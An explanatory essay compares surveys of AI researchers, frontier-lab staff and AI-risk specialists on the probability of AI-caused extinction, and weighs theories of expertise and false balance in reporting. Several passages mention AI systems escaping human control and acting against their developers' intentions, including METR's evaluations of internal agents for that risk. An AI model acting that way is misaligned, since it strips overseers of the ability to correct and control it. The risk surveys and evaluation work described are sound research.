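# Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophic risk and AI policy

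## Why the choice of experts matters, and what makes someone an expert

How likely do experts think it is that AI will cause human extinction? Published answers run from below 1% to 25%, depending on whom the researchers asked. The low figures come from generalist forecasters with good records on short-run questions, while the 25% is the median answer of 59 people who work on such risks, in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* of February 2026, and it covers permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and "AGI" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.)

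The worry is that companies may build AI systems more capable than people and then lose control of them, or that somebody may use such systems to do enormous harm. Specialists have long disagreed about this. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked computer scientists about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs. Of those who answered, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Legislators, journalists and AI assistants now have to tell other people what experts think about these risks, so they first have to decide who the experts are.

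The reference class is the group of people whose opinions someone counts when reporting what "experts" think. A proportional account gives each view space and weight according to its support among the relevant experts. Changing the reference class changes the proportional account, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Extinction risk and catastrophic risk also need to be kept apart. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Some surveys add permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. This addition can matter a great deal. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as a million deaths or more, and each study sets its own threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology set it at 10 million deaths in *AI and the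 Future of National Security*. According to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), its respondents ranged from former US under secretaries to retired flag officers, and 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe. Their median estimate was therefore below 5%, even though this harm is less severe than the one to which the safety leaders gave 25%.

The median and the mean are the usual ways of turning many answers into one number. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%. The median is the middle answer, 3%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 4%. If the most worried person says 89% instead of 9%, the median stays at 3% but the mean rises to 20%. A newspaper could calculate either figure correctly and report it as "what experts think". Among the 59 safety leaders, whose answers ran from 5% to 95%, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

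### Four groups, one questionnaire

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such a machine existing. Then, assuming that it would exist at some point, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

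| Group | How Müller and Bostrom recruited it | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
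| EETN | Mailing list of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors in Microsoft's academic search engine | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The groups nearly agree about when such machines will arrive, but their estimates of the chance that the result is a catastrophe differ three- or fourfold. The difference is between people who attended a conference on the theory or future of AI and people whom Müller and Bostrom found through a professional body or a citation count.

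The overall figure of 18% owes a lot to who bothered to reply. The two conference groups made up 36% of the people invited and 68% of the answers. If each group counted in proportion to the number invited, the overall mean would be about 12%; if each group counted equally, it would be 14%. (Müller and Bostrom also counted a person who belonged to two groups once in each.)

The samples are small, and the paper gives only means for this question. If one person in the TOP100 group changed their answer from 0% to 100%, the group's mean would rise by more than three points, so the gap between 6% and 8% is not informative. The gap between 8% and 24% is harder to dismiss, since about five of the 29 would have to make that change to close it. The date estimates show how much outliers can shift a mean. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, and the overall mean was 2081, while the median was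 2040.

Some people refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI research who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that people who shared his view would not respond, so they wrote personally to 28 non-respondents to press them to answer, and three did. The dates these three predicted did not suggest that non-respondents expected machine intelligence later than respondents did, but three people are too few to settle that. The check also covered only dates, so it does not show whether non-respondents were less worried about catastrophe.

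Each way of recruiting implies a different idea of what an expert is. The citation list selects people whose work other researchers use, while the conferences selected people who had chosen to spend several days on the subject. Philosophers and sociologists had asked which idea is better well before the survey.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. He defined an expert in the strong sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a domain and can apply them to new questions in it. Knowing more than most people is not enough if most people know very little. In the weak sense, an expert is anyone who knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly, even if that person draws the wrong conclusion from them. Nobody yet knows the true probability that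 AI causes extinction, so on that question a layperson can hope to confirm expertise only in the weak sense.

Goldman listed five things a layperson can look at when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, what qualified judges think of the rivals (as reflected in their degrees and posts), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. Laypeople have difficulty checking the arguments directly, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman took that as a fallible sign that the first side knows more.

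Counting heads works only under a condition that people often forget. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. The weight of their joint agreement is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Suppose X would believe the claim with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. The first bracket is 4, so a listener who started at 50% should move to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and judged the claim independently, the second bracket is also 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and the listener should move to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X believes, Y would have agreed with X whether or not the claim was true, so the second bracket is 1 and the listener should stay at 80%. Goldman showed that this also holds for someone who copies X only some of the time, as long as the copying is no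 more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Even a thousand such followers would leave the listener at 80%. A small group of reliable people who think for themselves can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group of followers. Goldman's example was that creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary biologists.

On interests, he cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias is worse for the layperson when a whole discipline shares it, because everyone qualified to point it out is also biased.

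Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. If an astronomer's predictions keep proving correct, outsiders can recognise the skill without having it themselves. Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of human extinction if it came true. Nearer predictions about AI can be scored, but skill at making them may not carry over to predicting extinction.

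### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes levels of expertise by what a person can do in a field. Collins and Evans drew these levels from their own experience as sociologists. A sociologist who begins studying physicists has no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, the sociologist can discuss the work intelligently and follow the disputes, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the further ability to add to the physics itself, which few visiting sociologists acquire.

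Collins and Evans give experience more weight than formal qualifications. After fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists advised the local sheep farmers but were reluctant to take advice from them. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills. Collins and Evans counted them as contributory experts whose knowledge the scientists should have added to their own. By the same reasoning, they give a scientist no more authority than any other citizen on questions outside the scientist's own field.

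This is useful for sorting people within a field, but much less so for deciding which field a question belongs to. Collins and Evans treated the choice of relevant fields as an earlier and separate judgement, and admitted that they had almost nothing to say about how to make it. Most of the disagreement over who counts as an expert on extinction from AI is about which fields are relevant.

### A professor and a risk analyst

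Suppose a machine-learning professor who trains language models puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 1%, and a risk analyst puts it at 20%. The analyst has spent six years at a nonprofit studying how people might lose control of AI systems, and follows the technical papers but doesn't write any. A layperson who applies the tests one by one might get results like these.

| Test | The professor | The analyst | Who comes out ahead |
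| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | Knows how the systems work, has read little about extinction | Has met most of the objections before and has replies ready | The analyst |
| Agreement | Most colleagues give low figures | Most colleagues give high figures | Depends on whose colleagues count |
| Credentials | A chair, prizes, thousands of citations | A post in a young field with no standard qualification | The professor |
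| Interests | Company grants, and a career that depends on progress in AI | A salary from donors who think the risk is serious | Neither |
| Track record | Experiments that other laboratories have repeated, no scored forecasts | Some scored forecasts about AI progress, none about catastrophe | Depends on which record is relevant |
| Contributory expertise | In machine learning | In the study of AI risk, if that is a field | Depends on the field |

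Only two rows give a clear winner, and the winner is different in each. Three of the others depend on whether the chance of extinction is a question about machine learning. If it is, the professor contributes to the relevant field and the analyst can only discuss it well. If it is mostly a question about how institutions, weapons and competing governments behave once powerful AI exists, the professor is a scientist outside the specialism, and Collins and Evans would give the professor's 1% estimate no more authority than a neighbour's.

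The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones, but argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that a layperson cannot break the tie by applying them more carefully, because doing so takes the expertise the layperson lacks. A practised debater will have smooth replies whether or not they are sound, which ought to lower anyone's confidence in the analyst's win on arguments. Independence is even harder to judge. Scientists rely on one another all the time, for good reasons, and only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from herding. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the analyst's colleagues agree because they have all read the same few authors, or whether the professor's colleagues agree because they have all picked up the same dismissive attitude from their supervisors. Levy thinks people really use the criteria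 to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will give the credentials row more weight, side with the professor, and feel that the tests have decided it.

### False balance

An editor who cannot choose between the two might give each of them half the article. That is fair if experts are evenly divided, but otherwise it is false balance, meaning equal space for views with unequal support. The standard example is climate change. About 97% of climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, yet many news reports have paired one of them with a denier.

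Quoting one expert from each side can distort readers' sense of how much experts agree, even when readers have the correct count. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed online participants how many critics had given each of ten films a good, mixed or bad review. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most favourable review and one from the most hostile. These readers distinguished less sharply between films that critics broadly liked and films that divided them, even though everyone could see the full tally. The effect was modest, and it was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. Koehler then repeated the test with a panel of economists and questions such as a carbon tax. Participants who read one comment from each side saw less agreement among the economists.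 They were also less inclined to think the agreement strong enough to guide government policy, even where about nine in ten of the panel agreed.

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists quote both sides and say where most experts stand. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR ask their reporters to do this. It seems to help. *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, from Northwestern University, describes research in which telling readers about the wider consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's results suggest that this undoes only part of the damage.

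But whether "most experts" hold a view depends on who counts as an expert. Koehler could use existing groups, the critics tracked by a review website and a standing panel of economists from leading American universities. Climate reporters can count climate scientists. The editor with the professor and the analyst has no agreed list. The analyst's 20% would have looked high among the people on Müller and Bostrom's citation list but ordinary among the participants at their Oxford conferences. Equal space might be false balance in favour of either the analyst or the professor, and the editor cannot know which without first deciding which group of experts to count.

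The editor also needs a count of answers to the right question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk. The other 97% are not necessarily on the professor's side, because the question asked only for their greatest worry. A researcher who thinks extinction has a one in ten chance could still have answered "misinformation". The result therefore isn't comparable to the climate figure, which is the share of people who accept a claim.

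## The case for machine-learning researchers

The people who build AI systems and study how they work are the most natural choice of experts. Any account of how people might lose control of AI depends on technical claims, for example that training can give a system goals its developers never intended, or that the developers' tests would fail to reveal those goals. Researchers in the field work on questions like these. An economist or a military historian would have to rely on someone else for the answers, probably a machine-learning researcher.

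Machine-learning researchers are also easy to list. Anyone can collect the names of everyone who published at the leading conferences in a given year, and a sceptic can reproduce the list. That leaves the compiler little room to add allies or drop opponents.

Researchers don't get onto a list of the most-cited authors because of their opinions about extinction. Reviewers accept a paper on image recognition because the method works, whatever its authors think about humanity's future. The list therefore avoids one kind of selection effect, the distortion that arises when people join a group or answer a survey partly because of the opinion that the survey measures. Müller and Bostrom's Oxford conferences had attracted people who already cared about the long-run future of AI, and those attendees' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe was three times that of the most-cited authors.

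Researchers' opinions matter even to someone who distrusts their numerical estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to worry less. She adds that a government deciding whether to speed up or restrain a technology is already relying on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

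Grace's team points out that someone can know how a system works without knowing how governments will react to it or being good at forecasting. Many machine-learning experts also have little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the latest with published results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The team identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them and wrote to them all in October 2023. Of those messages, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778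 people replied, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and offered $50 for taking part.

The team asked every respondent a question much like Müller and Bostrom's about five long-run outcomes, but defined "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked almost all of them a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

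| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An "extremely bad" outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

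The median in the last row is double the median in the second, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so can't be more likely than all of them together. The two groups differed only by chance, so the doubling is a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. The last row's wording also produced a median of 10% in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

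The means differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general wording in the second row, but the mean for the question with five outcomes was 9%. "Extremely bad" is, if anything, the broader description, so respondents probably gave lower numbers because they also had to assign probabilities to the other four outcomes. A journalist could accurately report 5%, 9%, 10% or 16% from this one survey.

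Of these figures, the 9% is the fairest to compare with Müller and Bostrom's 8% for the most-cited authors and 6% for the Greek association, because the format is nearly the same. It came a decade later, from roughly a hundred times as many answers as either of those groups gave, and was only slightly higher. AI Impacts had found a mean of 14% in 2022, but the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

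Many researchers in the survey were unsure whether AI would turn out well or badly. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Most people invited to take the survey did not reply, which could have biased the 5% median. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to reply. But most of these characteristics had no clear connection with people's answers. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human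 machines. The median among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little was also 5%.

These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but even a small one would move the headline figure. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone the team reached would fall below 5%. The survey is much better evidence that some researchers in the field are worried than it is for the exact median. About 1,570 published researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and they would be about 9% of everyone reached even if every non-respondent would have given a lower number.

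The answers behind the 5% also date from October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts carried out its next survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". That notice was still up in June 2026, and no results seem to have come out since.

### Researchers who objected

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He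 also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit.

His first objection applies to the question with five outcomes. The three direct questions did not require any assumptions, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered 0%. The medians for those questions were at least as high, so the assumption does not explain the 5%. His second objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts estimated that a typical respondent took 16 minutes to complete the questionnaire, and nobody had to give reasons for a probability.

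Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He also thought such vague talk distracts people from more urgent problems. Grace replied that nobody had to stop asking about other risks, but at least one survey of researchers should include questions about this one. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her requests for work. She suspected other busy senior people would do the same, leaving junior researchers overrepresented. She was at least partly right, since highly cited authors did reply less often. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

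Mitchell's other complaint is more damaging to the case for a publication list. AI Impacts had not included the conferences on AI and ethics, which she called the top venues for that subject. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues to the two it had used before, which barely changed the results, but those four were also general AI and machine-learning venues. Anyone can check a list of authors, but someone first has to decide which conferences count. This list leaves out ethics researchers who study how AI systems fail the public, although they are AI researchers in the ordinary sense.

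Some researchers suggested that effective altruism may have influenced the questions, because several of AI Impacts' funders support the movement, which treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace told Scientific American that this criticism was "probably hard to head off", but pointed out that she had also written about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ, she wrote that money for this kind of work was easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

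Refusals like Dietterich's could still raise the result, if the people who dislike such questions also tend to think the risk is low. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could say why they were not taking part. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace guessed from this that such motives might account for something like 10% of refusals, though she thought even that was unlikely, and twelve responses are too few to show much either way.

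### The University College London survey of 2024

The University College London team, whose 3% figure Karanam reported, thought it was a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities and wanted to hear in their own words what worried them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of 165,226 people who had posted papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. The papers were categorised under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language. In June 2024 the team wrote to 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and paid nobody. It analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries.

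This group is broader than the authors AI Impacts surveyed. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or other research organisations.

The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 written answers. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 answers.

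That percentage depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges that it took subjective judgement. The team used separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because one answer could go into as many as three categories, these four and existential risk might together cover from 4% to 12% of the answers. At 12% they would outnumber malicious use, though other categories can be combined too: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together made up nearly a quarter. An answer about terrorists designing a virus with AI might well have gone under malicious use, whereas AI Impacts' general question would cover extinction by that route.

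Half of researchers can see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad while only 3% put existential risk first, because a person can think such an outcome is possible and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts' own survey suggests that many do. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh.

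The London question left respondents to decide whether to weigh a risk's likelihood, severity or nearness. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread false information before the next election, and thinks there is a 5% chance it will cause extinction at some unknown date, could reasonably name either risk.

However, the 3% does not support the 5%, because it would fit equally well if the median researcher put extinction at 0.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues see the result as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on long-term, speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology. The result is good evidence of what researchers are thinking about, but not of how likely they consider extinction.

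### What each team says about the other

Grace wrote that the University College London survey had a response rate of 4%, but O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. The figures differ because the 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers the team analysed. The 15% for AI Impacts excludes emails that bounced, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not report making that adjustment. The table's response rates for both surveys are calculated from all invitations sent.

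| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | University College London, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (13.8%), some of them unfinished | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did two to three times better at every stage. The $50 probably helped, since in a trial, people it offered money replied much more often than people it didn't. A higher response rate leaves less room for selection effects, but in both surveys the great majority of people contacted did not reply.

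Grace also complained that the London team had excluded 20% of its completed questionnaires, had not reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and had not chosen its population transparently. In its 2026 paper, the team answers some of this by explaining where the names came from and saying that it kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box. It does not compare the people who replied with those who did not, and it assumes that some self-selection took place.

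O'Donovan and colleagues say that the framing of AI Impacts' survey questions undermined their value. They object that AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they disagree. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, which reduced thousands of answers to a single number, but it is less fair to the survey itself, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of opinion, stressed how much their respondents disagreed, and named framing effects as a reason to doubt the forecasts.

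Neither team's criticisms show that the other's main result is wrong. Only AI Impacts' survey can be used to report what researchers think about the probability of extinction, but the London survey is the better guide to what they would bring up themselves.

### Other ways of counting AI researchers

Survey results have varied with the researchers and questions chosen, and Grace and colleagues summarise several. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to divide 100% among the five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who publish on computational linguistics, the field that language models come from. About 36% of the 327 respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.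 Respondents could agree without thinking such a catastrophe likely, since an event with a 2% chance may still be plausible.

A 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members often seems to point the other way. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing it directly. Neither result measures how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. A member could doubt that scaling would be enough, expect somebody to find another method, and fear the consequences. In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, at 5% against 1%.

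So the meaning of a summary that begins "AI researchers think" depends on who is counted as an AI researcher. The term may refer to people with a paper at one of six venues, people who posted on arXiv, members of a professional association, or computational linguists. It may also refer to staff at the few companies that train the most capable systems, but none of these surveys measured that group separately.

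### Inside the leading companies

Company researchers have a good claim to know more than other authors because they work with models their employers have not yet released and can see how quickly the next ones are improving. If professors have authority because they are familiar with the technology, company researchers should have more.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at what the authors call frontier AI companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews covered AI systems that could do AI research and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI designs a better one until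 the process no longer needs people.

Twenty of the 25 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were, though one professor expected people to become the bottleneck in research and companies to try to remove them "by all means". Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research, and half of them expected companies to keep such models to themselves. If they are right, researchers outside the companies will know less and less about the systems they are supposed to be experts on.

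The interviews can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and one in eight took part. They found ten participants through professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme, and through recommendations from earlier participants. They found most of the others through papers or workshops on closely related subjects, such as self-improving AI. This is a sensible way to find people who have thought about automated research, but it loses the main advantage of using machine-learning researchers as a reference class, which was that nobody chose them for their interest in the risk.

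A year later, some company researchers volunteered their views publicly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two of the company's research leaders then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior people were generally more concerned.

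The concern extended beyond one company. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

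Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the typical answer in 2023, and it stands out for its outcome and timeframe rather than its size. About 41% of AI Impacts' respondents had given at least 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment within a century, while Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction alone within a decade. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from his inside knowledge, how much from three further years of progress in AI, and how much from his choice of alignment as his life's work.

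Coxon and Marks were also making claims about their colleagues that a survey could check, but neither cited one. Marks's remark about seniority is interesting because AI Impacts had found almost no such pattern among authors in 2023. Senior staff at Anthropic may know something that senior academics don't, or the company may promote people who share its founders' concerns. Marks may also talk mostly to the colleagues who are worried. A researcher at the same company who thinks the danger is small has less reason to say so publicly and might be reluctant to contradict senior colleagues.

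Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon told an interviewer he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which at least weakens that explanation in his case. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models, but they also call the warnings impossible to validate. Outsiders have to take the evidence on trust, which is the difficulty Goldman described for laypeople.

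Eminence does not settle the matter either, because eminent researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and both would rank near the top of any list by citations. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026), Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both say that any such number is a wild guess.

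If frontier company staff are the right people to count, someone needs to survey a representative sample of them, including the engineers who make chips run faster and the teams that build products. The people who spoke up in September 2026 were not representative. Hubinger and Marks are machine-learning researchers, but they also lead AI safety teams, so they would fit equally well on a list of AI-risk specialists.

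## The case for people who specialise in AI risk

Most machine-learning researchers build AI systems or study how they work. Judging how such a system could cause a disaster is a different skill. AI-risk specialists, whose main work is studying or reducing severe harm from AI, have spent years practising it.

Nuclear power developed a similar division of labour. The US had a Reactor Safeguards Committee early in the Cold War, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, describes the decades of work on accident probabilities that followed. That work led to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as significant routes to a meltdown. Both contributed to the 1979 accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

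The specialists were right about how a reactor could fail, but their estimates of how often it would were much less convincing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that, shortly before the accident, reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for ignoring how uncertain the probabilities were.

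AI-risk specialists have even less data to calculate with than nuclear engineers did. The engineers could count pump and valve failures in running reactors, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Still, the analogy doesn't justify ignoring technical knowledge, since nobody could have traced those reactor failures without understanding reactors.

### Who the specialists are

Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't. Governance researchers study what companies and governments are likely to do with powerful AI, and which rules would make a disaster less likely. Evaluators test specific AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

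Evaluators do the work most like reactor safety. For example, the nonprofit METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 for the risk that they would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. In a separate review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's own argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 automated AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Publishing papers doesn't give a professor this kind of access, so some evaluators know more about unreleased systems than most machine-learning researchers do.

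Some of what specialists know isn't in print. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, points out that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. This fits Collins and Evans's view that people learn a field by spending time among its members. But the lack of a written record makes Goldman's first test, the quality of each side's arguments, even harder for an outsider to apply.

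No degree or licence defines an AI-risk specialist, so survey organisers must choose their own criteria. One option is to select people by employer. Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 people, most of them at about a dozen organisations known for work on AI safety or governance, plus some independent researchers. Selecting by employer is quick and fairly easy to check, but it can miss people who study the same questions in ordinary university departments.

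### What specialists have estimated

Three surveys asked specialists for an overall probability that things go very badly.

| Survey | Answers | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020, safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021, people working on long-term AI risk | 44 of about 117 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
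| February 2026, Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

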